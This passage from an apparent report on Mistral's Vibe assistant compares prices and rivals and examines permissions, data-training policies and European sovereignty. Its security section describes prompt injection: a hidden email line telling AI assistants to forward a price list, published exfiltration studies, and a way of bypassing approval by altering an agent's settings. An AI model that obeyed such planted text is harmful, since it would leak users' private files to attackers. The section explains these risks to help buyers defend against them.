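The argument is much weaker when a company buys thousands of seats that few people use. For 5,000 employees, a $5 difference comes to $300,000 a year. If only 500 of them use the assistant, each has to save an extra hour a month to make up for it. Such a company may do better to pay only for what people use, since a full seat is a poor purchase for someone who asks a few questions a week. Gonzales estimates that a pilot with 25 people, each using a million input tokens a month, would cost about $28 in tokens with Google's pay-as-you-go pricing, compared with $750 for 25 seats. The $28 excludes storage and computing, which Google charges for separately, and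 an agent reads roughly a million tokens in just one of the bug fixes described earlier.

Public bodies with fixed budgets have a similar problem. A price difference of $5 per employee per month would cost a town hall with 200 employees $12,000 a year. Even if the better assistant saved staff time worth more than that, the town hall could only put the savings toward the software bill by employing fewer people or cutting overtime. It may also have little room to bargain. The Google Cloud price list for British public buyers includes no volume discount, even on spending above £5 million a year.

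The price gap between agents can be large when customers pay by the token. If one agent costs $3 per task and another $6, a company that runs 200 tasks a month will pay $600 more for the second. If its employees' time is worth $50 an hour, the second agent would have to save them 12 more hours a month than the first to make up the difference. It might do so on difficult programming, but the company would have to measure it. Mistral's low token prices could matter more to such a customer than the $5 it saves on a Pro subscription.

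### How the companies sell their agents

Offering one agent under one licence has become a weaker selling point for Mistral now that OpenAI and Anthropic include agents for both work and code in each paid seat. Futurum Group thought that buyers at large companies would care more about Vibe's reliability and how well it connects to their systems than about its name. Mistral's European infrastructure is a more distinctive selling point.

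OpenAI presents its Business plan as a shared workspace that draws on a company's own information. To keep the first purchase small, it invited customers in April to start with a few developers and no fixed fee, then expand (*Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams*, 2026). In June, OpenAI stopped offering these pay-as-you-go seats to new Business customers.

Anthropic lowered the price of its team seats in January, saying in *Updates to Claude Team* (2026) that it wanted to make the plan more accessible to growing teams. It sells Cowork and Claude Code under separate names, but one seat includes both. Customers can also use Claude inside Microsoft 365 and Chrome.

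Google and Microsoft can build on software that companies already own. Google's Spark agent works inside Gmail, Calendar and Docs. It can check a user's messages every morning and suggest what to do first, according to Engadget's *Google is expanding access to its Gemini Spark agentic AI assistant*. Google Cloud advertises a 30-day trial of Gemini Enterprise to small firms, with "no IT setup needed".

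Microsoft (2025) advertised its small-business Copilot as "Enterprise-quality AI, SMB-friendly price" (SMB stands for small and medium-sized business). For Cowork, it emphasises that the agent's requests and results pass through the security controls a customer has already set up in Microsoft 365, according to ITPro's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available*. This is a strong argument to an IT department that would otherwise have to approve and connect a new supplier. Mistral has to persuade the same department that Vibe is worth the extra work, even though it would save almost no money.

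Available adoption figures show how far ahead the US companies are, but not their market shares in Europe. OpenAI said in October 2026 that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to IntuitionLabs. Fast.io's *Claude Teams Plan Guide* says Anthropic had 34.4% of business AI spending in May, citing the Ramp AI Index. That index covers US customers of the payments company Ramp and normally counts the firms that pay for a product, not the amount they spend, so the figure is better read as a sign of Anthropic's reach among US businesses.

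Revenue allows a rough comparison of Mistral and Anthropic in Europe. Futurum Group reported in May that Mistral was aiming for €1 billion in revenue in 2026, and that Anthropic expected $10.9 billion in the second quarter alone. If Mistral met its target and still earned about 60% of its revenue in Europe, it would earn about €150 million there per quarter. Anthropic would need less than 2% of its revenue to come from Europe to match that. These totals include models sold to developers and other services, so they don't show how many European offices use Vibe or Claude. But they make it unlikely that Mistral leads its US rivals, even in Europe.

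## Permissions, approvals and the risk of hostile instructions

Vibe has four layers of control that an IT department needs to understand before giving the agent access to a company's mail and files. The connected service limits what the agent can reach, an administrator decides which functions it can use, the user approves sensitive actions, and Vibe shows a record of every tool call.

### Sending one file outside the company

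Suppose the product manager at the coffee machine company asks Vibe to email the October price list to Anna, a buyer at a shop chain. The file is in SharePoint, and the email will go out through Outlook.

The agent uses the manager's own SharePoint account, so it can open only the files that the manager can open. An administrator must also set up the SharePoint connector before anyone in the company can use it. But most managers can open many documents that should never leave the company, so the agent can open them too.

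Mistral AI's *Manage Connectors* describes three settings that an administrator can choose for each connector in a workspace (a team's part of the company's account). "Allowed" makes all of the connector's functions available, "Restricted" only selected ones, and "Blocked" none. If the administrator has restricted Outlook to searching and drafting, the agent can write the email but the manager has to send it. The settings apply to functions regardless of recipient, so the company would need a rule in its mail system to allow emails to colleagues but stop attachments going to outsiders.

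If the agent is allowed to send email, Vibe pauses the tool call and asks the manager for approval. Mistral advises users to check the recipient, subject and content before approving. For example, the manager may know two people named Anna, and the model may have taken the wrong one's address from an old conversation. The first two layers can't catch this mistake, because the manager has access to the file and the agent has permission to send email.

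Afterwards, the manager can check the address in the record of the tool call, which also shows whether the call succeeded. This can reveal a mistake quickly, but it can't undo sending the email.

### Controls for teams and automated jobs

Mistral extended administrators' controls on 24 June 2026. Mistral AI's *Bringing more control over your connectors* (2026) gives the example of a finance team that can access internal data but not the open web, while engineers at the same company have developer tools and internet access. Administrators can also switch off a single function, such as deleting files, without disconnecting the service.

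For GitHub and Slack, an administrator can connect a shared bot once for the whole organisation, so employees don't have to sign in individually. This may weaken the first layer of control. If the bot can read a Slack channel about salaries, employees who can't open that channel might be able to ask Vibe about it. A company would be wise to test this before adding the bot to private channels.

Automated jobs raise a similar question about whose access they use. Suppose the company's developers write a program that checks stock levels every night and posts them to Slack. If the program used one developer's key and private connectors, it might be able to read that developer's mailbox, and it could stop working when the developer left.

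Mistral AI's *Service accounts* describes a way around this. A service account is an identity for a program, with its own roles and credentials, and audit logs attribute actions to the program instead of a person. API keys also have a safer default. According to Mistral AI, a new key can use only the connectors shared with the workspace, unless its creator chooses to include private ones.

Service accounts are for programs that connect to Mistral's platform. A scheduled task in Vibe, such as the manager's Monday update, still depends on the permissions the manager has set, which apply only to the manager.

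### Which controls need which plan

Approval prompts and visible tool calls come with Work Mode on every plan. Several of the controls that a security department would ask for do not:

| Control | Lowest plan |
|---|---|
| Approval prompts and visible tool calls | Free |
| Data export and domain verification for the organisation | Team |
| Single sign-on | Enterprise |
| Audit logs | Enterprise |
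| Admin API | Enterprise |

Individuals on any plan can export their own data, which is a right under European data protection law.

An audit log is a central record of who did what and when. Mistral AI's *Audit logs reference* lists nearly 200 kinds of event, including connector calls, new service accounts and changes to the setting for model training. In May 2026, Mistral AI's *How do I enable audit logs for my Organization?* still said customers could not export these logs. The reference now describes an Admin API that lets a company's own software fetch the entries.

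Without an audit log, a ten-person department on the Team plan would have to investigate a leaked price list using the manager's conversation history and Outlook's sent folder. Those records may be enough to investigate one known email, but they would not help much if nobody knew which employee's agent had sent the file.

### Whether Mistral trains on customers' data

Mistral has changed its rules on training several times. When it introduced paid plans in February 2025, free users could not opt out unless they bought Pro, according to Neowin's *Mistral AI launches Android and iOS app, introduces free and paid tiers*. By November of that year, Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) let users opt out of all training on their conversations, with no exception for free users.

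The 2026 rows in the table below draw on Mistral AI's *Terms of Service for consumers in the European Economic Area* (2026) for April, its help page *Can I opt out of my input or output data being used* for July, and its help page *Do you use my user data to train your Artificial Intelligence models?* for November.

| Date | Free | Pro | Team | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Used, no opt-out | Used unless the user opts out | Not used by default | Not used by default |
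| November 2025 | Used unless the user opts out | Used unless the user opts out | Not used | Not used |
| April 2026 | Used unless the user opts out | Used unless the user opts out | Unclear | Not used |
| July 2026 | Used unless the user opts out | Used unless the user opts out | Not used by default | Not used by default |
| November 2026 | Used unless the user opts out | Used unless the user opts out | Used unless the customer opts out | Not used by default |

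Since February 2025, free users have gained a choice and Team customers have lost a protective default. The Team plan's position was unclear in April because Mistral had removed the plan from its privacy policy's list of excluded products. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, preserves the April wording, which excludes only Enterprise and the paid API.

Mistral's pages have also contradicted each other. In May 2026, Mistral told Pro customers in *Privacy* that it did not train on their conversations by default, although its consumer terms at the time allowed it. Customers on any plan are therefore better off checking the training switch itself, under Vibe's privacy settings in the Admin Console.

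The rules for connected services have also become less clear. Until July 2026, the privacy policy promised that Mistral would not train on data from third-party services that users connected. On 27 July, Mistral removed that promise, along with the sentence that excluded Enterprise and the paid API. It also widened its definition of "Input" to cover data that Vibe reads through connectors. These changes don't prove that Mistral has begun to train on customers' email, but if Mistral applies the new definition to its training rules, a Pro user who hasn't opted out may be sharing the contents of a connected mailbox for training, as well as typed requests.

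Mistral also rewrote its commercial terms in August. According to a machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), a single opt-in or opt-out rule replaced separate exceptions for each product. This is consistent with the November help page.

Opting out has exceptions. On any plan, if the manager clicks "thumbs down" on a poor draft of the price list email, Mistral may use that rating and the related text for training. Under the April consumer terms, Mistral may also improve its products using content that its moderation system has flagged.

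Users can open a Temporary Chat for a single sensitive question. Mistral leaves these conversations out of the user's history and out of training, and logs only that they took place, though it may keep data where the law requires it. Ordinary conversations stay on Mistral's servers until the user deletes them or the account. Mistral AI's *Can I activate Zero Data Retention (ZDR)?* says no Le Chat plan offered the option of storing nothing, because the product needs a conversation history.

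TechRadar's *Mistral Vibe review*, from July 2026, praises a "No Telemetry Mode" and calls it a contractual guarantee that Mistral will not train on anything a Pro subscriber types. Mistral's plan comparison has no feature of that name and lists only "Opt-out" for model training. TechRadar is probably describing the ordinary training switch, which is useful but has the exceptions above. The review also lists Mistral Large 3 at four times Mistral's own price, so its details need checking.

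### Prompt injection

A language model receives the user's request and the results of its tool calls as one text, so it can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from a stranger's. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts an instruction in an email, document or web page for an agent to read.

For example, the manager asks Vibe to summarise the week's email. One message, apparently from a packaging firm, contains a line of white text on a white background that tells AI assistants to forward the latest price list to a certain address. The manager can't see the line, but the model reads it like any other text. If the model follows it, the attacker gets the price list without breaking into the company's systems.

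In *Mistral Le Chat Agent Security Risks*, the security firm Adversa AI lists three conditions that together make such a theft possible: access to private data, contact with untrusted text and a way to send information out. An agent connected to a mailbox can meet all three through that connector alone, since the mailbox holds private messages, anyone can write to it and the agent can send email from it. Blocking web access for the finance team therefore reduces the risk but doesn't remove it if the team's agent can still use Outlook.

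#### Tests and known flaws

Adversa AI cites two studies that measured how often attacks succeed. *Imprompter* (2024) describes attacks on the live Le Chat service that extracted personal data with an 80% success rate. *ChatInject* (2025) tested hostile text that imitated the formatting that models use to separate one speaker's messages from another's. These attacks succeeded 32% to 52% of the time on leading models, including Mistral's.

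Neither number is a failure rate for Vibe today, because the first study predates connectors and Work Mode and the second covers a range of models. But even a low rate would be a problem, because an attacker can keep trying. If each hostile email had an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who sent 100 different ones would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Adversa AI gives Le Chat's defences 4 points out of 15, based on published research and Mistral's documentation. It gives none for monitoring, saying that Mistral documents no audit logs. Enterprise customers do have audit logs, so the score is too harsh for that plan.

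A researcher has also found a prompt injection flaw in Le Chat's email functions. *Mistral LeChat Data Exfiltration via Email Embedded Indirect Prompt Injection*, published by 0DIN, a programme that Mozilla founded to reward such discoveries, describes an attack that hid commands in an email to the victim. Le Chat then encoded data from the conversation and sent it to a web address the attacker controlled, along with the victim's IP address and browser details. 0DIN dates the disclosure to August 2025 and published its summary in March 2026. It rated the severity as low, and the summary does not mention a fix.

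US assistants have had similar problems. In 2026, researchers at Oasis found three flaws in Claude that an attacker could combine to steal sensitive information, starting from a Google ad. Anthropic had fixed one and was working on the others when TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai* appeared. Positive Technologies' *Vibe-coding as a new entry point into infrastructure* describes a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Studio that let attackers extract data. A company that chooses one of these products over Vibe would still face the same kind of risk.

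### What approval prompts stop and what they miss

In the example of the hidden line, an approval prompt can stop the theft. The manager asked only for a summary, so a request to email the price list to an unknown address should look wrong. The prompt appears even if the attacker has completely misled the model, because the software around the model controls when it appears.

This protection depends on the manager reading the prompt. Someone who has approved 50 correct emails may click Continue on the next one without looking at the address. Approving read-only functions in advance should help, since people are more likely to read prompts that appear rarely.

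If the manager chooses "Always allow" while sending the price list to five shops, the agent can send a sixth email later in the session without asking. Permission granted through the switch in the connector's settings lasts beyond the session. Adversa AI criticises this permission for having no expiry date and recommends that companies review such permissions every three months.

An attack can also change what the agent writes without changing the recipient. A hostile email might cause the model to put the wrong bank details in a reply to a real supplier. The approval prompt would show a familiar name and a plausible message, so the manager would notice the change only by comparing the account number with an earlier invoice.

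Some leaks may never trigger an approval request. In the flaw that 0DIN published, the attacker received the victim's IP address and browser details, which suggests that the victim's browser contacted the attacker's site, as it does when it loads an image. If so, the agent did not need to send an email, and Vibe would have had nothing to hold for approval. The defence has to be in the software that displays the answer, which could refuse to load images from unknown addresses.

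Other agents that rely on human confirmation have had the same weakness. In August 2025, Willison wrote in *The Summer of Johann* that attackers could bypass confirmation by changing an agent's settings so that it no longer required approval, and that companies had left many such flaws unfixed.

Scheduled tasks are riskier because nobody is watching them run. The manager's Monday run might read a week of messages from outside the company, any of which could contain a hostile instruction. If the manager has approved sending email in advance, the agent could forward a file, and the manager might learn of it only from the record. Mistral advises keeping unattended runs read-only. An administrator can enforce this by switching off the sending functions for the workspace, but then the agent couldn't send email for people there even when they are supervising it.

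### Flaws in the coding agent

Security researchers have found at least two serious flaws in the Vibe CLI. Both could let an attacker run a program on the developer's computer without having to mislead the model or get past an approval prompt.

The security firm Mindgard reported the first vulnerability on 12 December 2025, three days after Mistral released the Vibe CLI. According to Mindgard's *Mistral Vibe CLI Python Tools Code Execution*, Vibe automatically ran any custom tools it found in a project's folder when it started. A developer who downloaded a hostile project and opened it in Vibe would have run the attacker's code before typing a request.

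Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published details of the second flaw in August 2026. *CVE-2026-67623* (2026) rates its severity at 8.8 out of 10. Vibe checks the state of Git in the project's folder, and an attacker could change the project's Git settings so that this check started a program of the attacker's choice. The program would have the developer's full privileges, so it could read or delete private files. The flaw affects versions of Vibe before 2.23.3.

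OpenAI's Codex had a comparable problem. The security company DarkNavy reported in March 2026 that a specially prepared code repository could get past Codex's restrictions, in some cases without asking the user. According to Positive Technologies, OpenAI had left the flaw unfixed for more than two months, and DarkNavy found signs that attackers were already using it.

Developers can reduce this risk by keeping Vibe up to date and opening unfamiliar projects only in a sandbox, such as one of Mistral's cloud sessions.

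## The case for a European supplier, and its limits

Vibe costs about as much as its US rivals and faces the same kinds of attack, so Mistral's main argument to European companies and governments is about control. It calls its offer "sovereign AI", which it defined in its September 2026 funding announcement as control over the customer's data, the models, the computing power and the finished systems. This definition leaves out which country's law the supplier has to obey, although that is a common reason for preferring a European company.

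### Open weights and a choice of machines

Mistral's argument starts with open weights. The supplier of a closed model decides how long it stays available, whereas a customer with a copy of a model's weights can keep running it after the supplier retires it. When Mistral retired Devstral as a separate product in 2026, for example, companies that ran it on their own machines could keep using it.

In August 2026, Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* added that customers can look inside an open model, adapt it and keep what they build with it. Suppose the coffee machine company trains a model on 20 years of repair reports. If only the supplier has the weights, the company loses the trained model when it changes supplier. Mistral sells Forge, a platform for training custom models, and VentureBeat names Ericsson and the European Space Agency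 among its early partners.

Customers can use a model on Mistral's cloud, in a private part of another provider's cloud or on their own premises. Mistral said in August that most of its customers ran its models in their own data centres and cloud environments.

People on Vibe's Free, Pro and Team plans use Mistral's servers. Private deployment comes only with Enterprise, although developers can run the command-line agent offline with a local model. If the coffee machine company bought ten Team seats, it would have a European supplier but not the independence that Mistral offers to banks.

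Mistral also announced in August that its cloud would offer GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Offering a Chinese model is consistent with Mistral's argument for European independence, because once the weights are on Mistral's machines, Z.ai can't switch the model off and Mistral doesn't need to send Z.ai its customers' text.

### The data centres

Mensch told the summit audience that a company selling AI to large businesses has to "own the full stack", including the machines. When it launched its cloud service in 2025, Mistral argued that "two or three powerful companies" should not be the only owners of AI infrastructure. According to VentureBeat, Mistral is investing €4 billion in data centres in France and Sweden. The table shows the three main sites. Training produces a model, and inference runs it to answer requests, including those from Vibe.

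| Site | Size | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris | 40 to 44 megawatts | Mainly training | In use since early 2026 |
| Les Ulis, south of Paris | 10 megawatts | Inference | Due in the third quarter of 2026, opening unconfirmed |
| Borlänge, Sweden | €1.2 billion investment | To host Nvidia's next generation of chips | Due in 2027 |

The status of the first site is slightly uncertain. VentureBeat reported in May that Mistral had been training models there since early 2026, but an NVIDIA blog post from around the middle of the year described Mistral as still building a 44-megawatt data centre. Both could be right if Mistral opened the site in stages.

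As of early December, Mistral appears to have announced neither the opening of Les Ulis nor a delay. Its product page, *The frontier AI cloud*, includes services from August, but the timeline there stops in March 2026. Les Ulis may be running without an announcement, but a customer whose plans depend on it should ask Mistral.

Mistral rents its space in Les Ulis, though it presents the site as a way to gain "direct control over capacity". Digital Realty (2026), a data centre company listed on the New York Stock Exchange, announced on the day of the summit that it would host Mistral's 10-megawatt cluster at its Paris South campus. Structure Research's *Mistral AI deploys with Digital Realty in Paris, France* (2026) confirms that the campus is in Les Ulis. A landlord normally can't read what is on a tenant's machines, but it controls the building and the power supply.

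The two French sites have a combined capacity of about 50 megawatts. Mistral wants 200 megawatts by 2027 and one gigawatt by 2030, so its capacity has to grow twentyfold in four years. Seven banks lent it $830 million in March 2026. In August it began selling future capacity as "European Compute Units". Customers pay for these over several years and can spend them on Mistral's cloud services once the capacity exists.

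The first five organisations to sign up were the travel technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM, the French state financial institution Caisse des Dépôts, and ASML. They committed for about five years and can't leave early, according to *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026). They therefore share the risk that Mistral builds late. Stanciuc also points out that ASML had led Mistral's previous funding round, so its order is weaker evidence of demand than one from a company with no stake in Mistral.

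### Where the data is stored

A company that asks for sovereign AI may want its data stored in Europe, a supplier that foreign courts can't reach, or a service that nobody abroad can cut off. A product can meet one of these needs without meeting the others.

Storage is the easiest to arrange. Since August, users of Mistral's API have been able to choose whether its models process their text in Europe or the United States. Mistral advertises the same regional controls for Vibe on its cloud. It makes an exception for "limited, safeguarded transfers" to subcontractors outside the chosen region, so a company with strict rules would need to read Mistral's list of subcontractors.

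US companies compete on this point too. Futurum Group reported in May that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were each building "sovereign" cloud services and versions of their AI that run on the customer's premises. A company that only needs its files to stay in Europe therefore doesn't need a European supplier.

Choosing Vibe also leaves the original files where they are. The product manager's emails stay in Outlook and the price list stays in SharePoint, both run by Microsoft. Vibe reads them through connectors, and Mistral then stores the conversation and the draft, so the company now uses a European supplier as well as an American one.

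### Whose law reaches the supplier

The US CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data) of 2018 requires cloud and communications providers subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data they control in response to a valid warrant or similar order, even if the data is on a server abroad. Storing data in Europe therefore does not by itself prevent US authorities from obtaining it. A US court could, for example, order Microsoft to produce an email stored in Dublin. The authorities need a legal basis for each request, however, and the provider can challenge an order.

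Futurum Group credits Mistral with "no CLOUD Act exposure", which is probably too strong. US jurisdiction can extend to a foreign company that does enough business in the country, and Mistral offers to process data there. A US court would still find it harder to enforce an order against a company based in Paris than against an American one. If the customer runs the model on its own machines, Mistral has no conversations to hand over.

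Vibe would give the coffee machine company some protection for the requests its staff type and the drafts the agent writes, but a US court could still obtain the company's emails from Microsoft. French authorities can also demand data from Mistral under French law. That changes little for a customer in France, but for one in Singapore or Morocco, Mistral is a foreign supplier, just as Microsoft is.

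### Whether someone can cut the service off

Before June 2026, the risk of a government cutting off a commercial AI service was mostly hypothetical. On 12 June, US officials imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing national security and the possibility that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic responded by suspending all access to both models, according to 凤凰网科技's *美管制Anthropic正中对手下怀* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider's coverage. It restored access on 1 July.

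Storing data in Europe would not have helped, because customers had lost access to the model, not to their data. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) reported the next day that Europeans were calling the episode a "wake-up call". The European Commission warned that the US export controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). France's minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, said in RTL's *L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West* (2026) that the suspension would allow Europe to reduce its technological dependence.

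Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, had been making this case for at least a year. At London Tech Week in June 2025, he said that European companies needed to be able to turn their AI systems on and off themselves, without leaving that power to another country. In May 2026, he told the French National Assembly that Europe had two years to build its own AI infrastructure or depend permanently on US technology companies. After the withdrawal, he cited it as a reason to choose Mistral's models, according to 凤凰网科技.

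Days later, Mensch announced on social media that Mistral would release a new open-weight model in the summer. Baba Aissa (2026) wrote in *On s’est retrouvés sous les projecteurs* that Mensch was taking advantage of unusual public attention, and linked that attention to the Chaton Fat joke and a French government plan. It is therefore hard to tell how much the withdrawal itself helped Mistral. The withdrawal made the company's argument easier to understand, but Mistral has not said how many customers it won as a result.

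The protection depends on how a customer uses Mistral. A bank that keeps the model's weights on its own machines would still have a working model regardless of any government order, though it might not get the next version. A Vibe subscriber relies on Mistral's servers, so a decision by Mistral, a French court or the French government could interrupt the service. A French company may reasonably find that risk easier to accept than dependence on the US government.

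| What the customer uses | Where the model processes text | Whose law reaches the operator | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| US assistant with European storage | Depends on the contract | US and European | The supplier or the US government |
| Vibe on Mistral's cloud | Europe or the US, with limited transfers elsewhere | French and European, possibly US | Mistral or the French authorities |
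| Mistral model in a US company's cloud | The region the customer chooses | US and European | The cloud provider, but the customer can move an open model |
| Mistral model on the customer's own machines | The customer's premises | That of the customer's own country | Nobody outside at short notice |

Self-hosting is also the most expensive of these options for a small company, which would need its own GPUs and someone to maintain them. The June withdrawal affected two models for less than three weeks. A department of ten could prepare for a similar event more cheaply by keeping its skills and documents in formats another assistant can read and having a second supplier in mind.

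### Nvidia's chips and foreign money

Mistral's own infrastructure depends on US technology. ActuIA's *EDF, BMW, Airbus* (2026) reports that the data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel has 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips, and that almost every company developing leading models also relies on Nvidia. The US government can restrict chip exports just as it restricted Anthropic's models.

A chip ban would work more slowly, though. Vibe would keep running on Mistral's installed machines, but Mistral couldn't replace chips as they failed or expand its capacity. Borlänge, for instance, is waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips, called Vera Rubin. Mensch has said that Mistral is exploring chips of its own, but Futurum Group points out that much richer companies have struggled to do this quickly.

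Critics can also point to Mistral's shareholders. Samsung led the €3 billion round in September, and the investors included Nvidia, BlackRock, Salesforce's investment arm and the US venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst. On the European side, the Scaleup Europe Fund was a co-lead. The European Commission set up this fund of about €5 billion so that large European technology companies would not have to raise money abroad, according to *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026). ASML was Mistral's largest shareholder in May, according to VentureBeat.

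A minority shareholder can't normally order a company to hand over customers' data or shut down a service, so foreign investment does not by itself remove the legal advantage of a French supplier, though a sale of the company could. Mistral's September announcement lists the investors but not their stakes or voting rights, so it is hard for customers to judge how likely a sale is.

Microsoft's role raises a different problem. On 21 July 2026, Microsoft and Mistral (2026) announced that Microsoft would use part of Mistral's computing capacity in Europe. They said the deal was worth multiple billions of dollars but did not give its exact value or the amount of computing power, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft strikes 'multi-billion dollar' deal for Mistral's AI computing power*. *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes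 Microsoft as funding Mistral's expansion and reports that it took no new equity stake. EU competition authorities had looked into the two companies' relationship before.

Microsoft is becoming a very large customer of Mistral. This gives Mistral income to build with, but some of the capacity it advertises as a way to European independence will run a US company's cloud services. Mistral could also come to depend on Microsoft's payments.

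The deal also lets customers run Mistral's models on Microsoft's Azure software in places with no outside connection, such as a secure government site. Patience (2026), in *Microsoft and Mistral Expand Ties*, notes that Microsoft presented this as one of several options for sovereignty, not as its default. A government that already uses Microsoft could therefore get much of the protection against being cut off without buying directly from Mistral.

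### Contracts and revenue

At the summit, Mistral highlighted partnerships with Airbus, BMW and the French energy company EDF. The EDF agreement runs for five years and covers work including nuclear engineering. ActuIA found no detailed public figures for the value of any of the three partnerships, and no deployment schedule. This is common in business software, but it means outsiders can't tell a large contract from a small trial.

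The main exception ActuIA found in France is a framework contract for the Caisse des Dépôts group and related bodies, worth up to €140 million before tax over four years at most. It covers 19 organisations, including La Poste and La Banque Postale, and starts with 40,000 Mistral licences, which could grow to 100,000. If all 100,000 licences ran for the full four years, the maximum would equal about €29 per person per month, compared with about €21 for a Vibe Team seat. The contractors are the IT companies Sopra Steria and Computacenter, so part of the money may pay for their work. Even if Mistral received all of it, €35 million a year would be 3.5% of its revenue target.

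That target is €1 billion for 2026, five times the €200 million that Futurum Group gives for 2025. Early in 2026, annualised revenue had just passed $400 million, or about €28 million a month. If monthly revenue started the year at that level and grew by the same amount each month, it would have to reach about €138 million in December for the year to total €1 billion.

Mensch also said in March that Mistral was on track to pass $1 billion in annual recurring revenue. This is an easier goal, because only the most recent income has to reach that pace. Again assuming steady growth, Mistral could pass $1 billion in October and still finish the year with only about €650 million in revenue. In September it published its number of large customers but no new revenue figure, so its progress towards the target is unclear.

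Some of the best-known customers also have a financial interest in Mistral's success. BNP Paribas is a customer, a lender and an investor, and HSBC is a customer and a lender. Luxembourg, whose government works with Mistral, invested in September. These organisations may well have invested because they liked the product, but a customer with no such ties would be more convincing evidence.

### Customers of the models and customers of Vibe

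Most of the public evidence of demand is about Mistral's models. BNP Paribas runs them on its own premises because of its security requirements, and the platform in its corporate and investment banking division has 65,000 users, according to VentureBeat. This supports Mistral's claim that a large bank can use its models without sending data to an outside cloud, but it does not show that bankers use Vibe.

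French universities have a similar arrangement. According to *MISTRAL ESR* (2026), a presentation from February, they can access the model Mistral Medium through a regional data centre linked to the University of Rennes. Their own software sends text to the model, and staff and students don't need a Vibe account.

| Customer | What it uses | Is it Vibe? |
|---|---|---|
| BNP Paribas | Models on the bank's own machines | No, the bank's own platform |
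| Airbus and BMW | AI for design and simulation | No |
| CMA CGM | Search software and speech models that produce alerts from audio | No |
| France Travail, the public employment service | Agents that help people look for work | No |
| French universities | Mistral Medium through an API | No |
| Caisse des Dépôts and related bodies | 40,000 licences at first | Possibly, but ActuIA does not name the product |

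The Caisse des Dépôts contract comes closest to evidence for Vibe, since companies usually buy assistants through per-person licences and pay for models by usage. A buyer considering Vibe for office work could ask Mistral to introduce them to a customer that uses Work Mode every day. BNP Paribas could tell them a lot about running Mistral's models securely, but perhaps very little about how well Vibe handles office tasks such as finding the right email.

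## One interface, a desktop app and Mistral Large 4, June to December 2026

When Mistral renamed Le Chat to Vibe in May 2026, it kept the old conversational mode as a separate tab. *le Chat is now Vibe*, a help page for existing users, lists the tab as "Still available". On 22 September, Mistral began merging the tab into Work. Over the next two months, it also released a desktop app and Mistral Large 4, its largest model so far.

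### The end of the Chat tab

Until September, users had to choose a tab before typing. Suppose the product manager at the coffee machine company asked in Chat what "ex works" means in a supplier's contract, and then wanted to know which other suppliers use the term. Answering the second question requires searching SharePoint and reading several contracts, a task meant for the Work tab.

In the merged interface, the manager can ask both questions in one conversation. A toggle switches between "fast", for quick replies, and "think", for tasks that take several steps. Mistral says users kept their plans, history and settings, and that the web address stayed the same. The toggle is simpler than the tabs, but users still have to guess how much work a question needs. If the manager leaves the toggle on "fast", Vibe might give a plausible answer after looking at too few contracts.

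Several features had existed only in Chat. Mistral lists a replacement for each:

| Feature in Chat | Replacement in the merged interface |
|---|---|
| Agents | Skills, which users call with @ |
| Think mode | The fast/think toggle |
| Deep Research | A built-in skill |
| Code Interpreter | A similar sandbox in Work, on paid plans |
| Memories | Knowledge |

Companies that had built their own Agents face the biggest change. An Agent in Le Chat was a separate assistant with its own instructions and tools. The coffee machine company might have built one for warranty questions and given it access only to the warranty documents. A skill instead adds instructions to the general agent, which can still use the employee's other connectors, so the employee can check a warranty and draft the reply to the customer in one conversation. But the company loses a simple way to restrict the assistant to one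 set of documents, and someone may have to rewrite the old instructions as a skill and test them again.

Knowledge, which replaces Memories, is harder to assess. Mistral describes it as "persistent knowledge that scales to your context and projects", which gives users little information about what happens to the individual facts they had saved. Anyone who relied on Vibe to remember, say, that a certain customer always orders in Swiss francs would be wise to check that it still remembers.

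Free users may also have lost the ability to run calculations on an uploaded file such as a sales table, because Mistral lists the new Code Interpreter only for paid plans. Paying users also gained tools that month for creating and analysing Excel files and for building interactive dashboards.

Mistral moved Free, Pro and Team accounts first. Enterprise customers get six months, during which an administrator can choose a date or start the move at once. Their Agents and other old features keep working until they move. If the six months began on 22 September, the last companies will move in late March 2027, but the deadline could be later because Mistral says Enterprise customers follow the others. The extra time would help a bank, for example, rewrite hundreds of Agents and retrain its staff.

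### Vibe Desktop

On 17 November, Mistral released Vibe Desktop for macOS and Windows, with a Linux version to follow. *Mistral Vibe gibt es jetzt als Desktop-App* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the app as Mistral's counterpart to OpenAI's Codex app and Anthropic's Claude Desktop. For developers, Vibe Desktop combines the local work of the CLI with the cloud sessions of Code Mode.

A local session suits the delivery-date bug if the tests need a database that exists only on the developer's machine. A cloud session runs in Mistral's sandbox, so the developer can close the laptop while it runs.

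The app also makes it easier to run several tasks on one project. Suppose the developer asks one agent to correct the delivery date and another to add a payment method. If both worked in the same folder, the first agent's tests could fail because of the second agent's half-finished code. Vibe Desktop avoids this with Git worktrees, which are extra folders that each hold a working copy of the project, normally on its own branch. Each agent edits and tests its own copy, and the developer can follow both tasks and review the changes in the app.

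If both agents change the same lines, someone still has to reconcile the branches, as with parallel cloud sessions. A new worktree also lacks files that Git doesn't track, which often include installed packages and passwords for test systems, so the agent may have to set these up before it can run the program.

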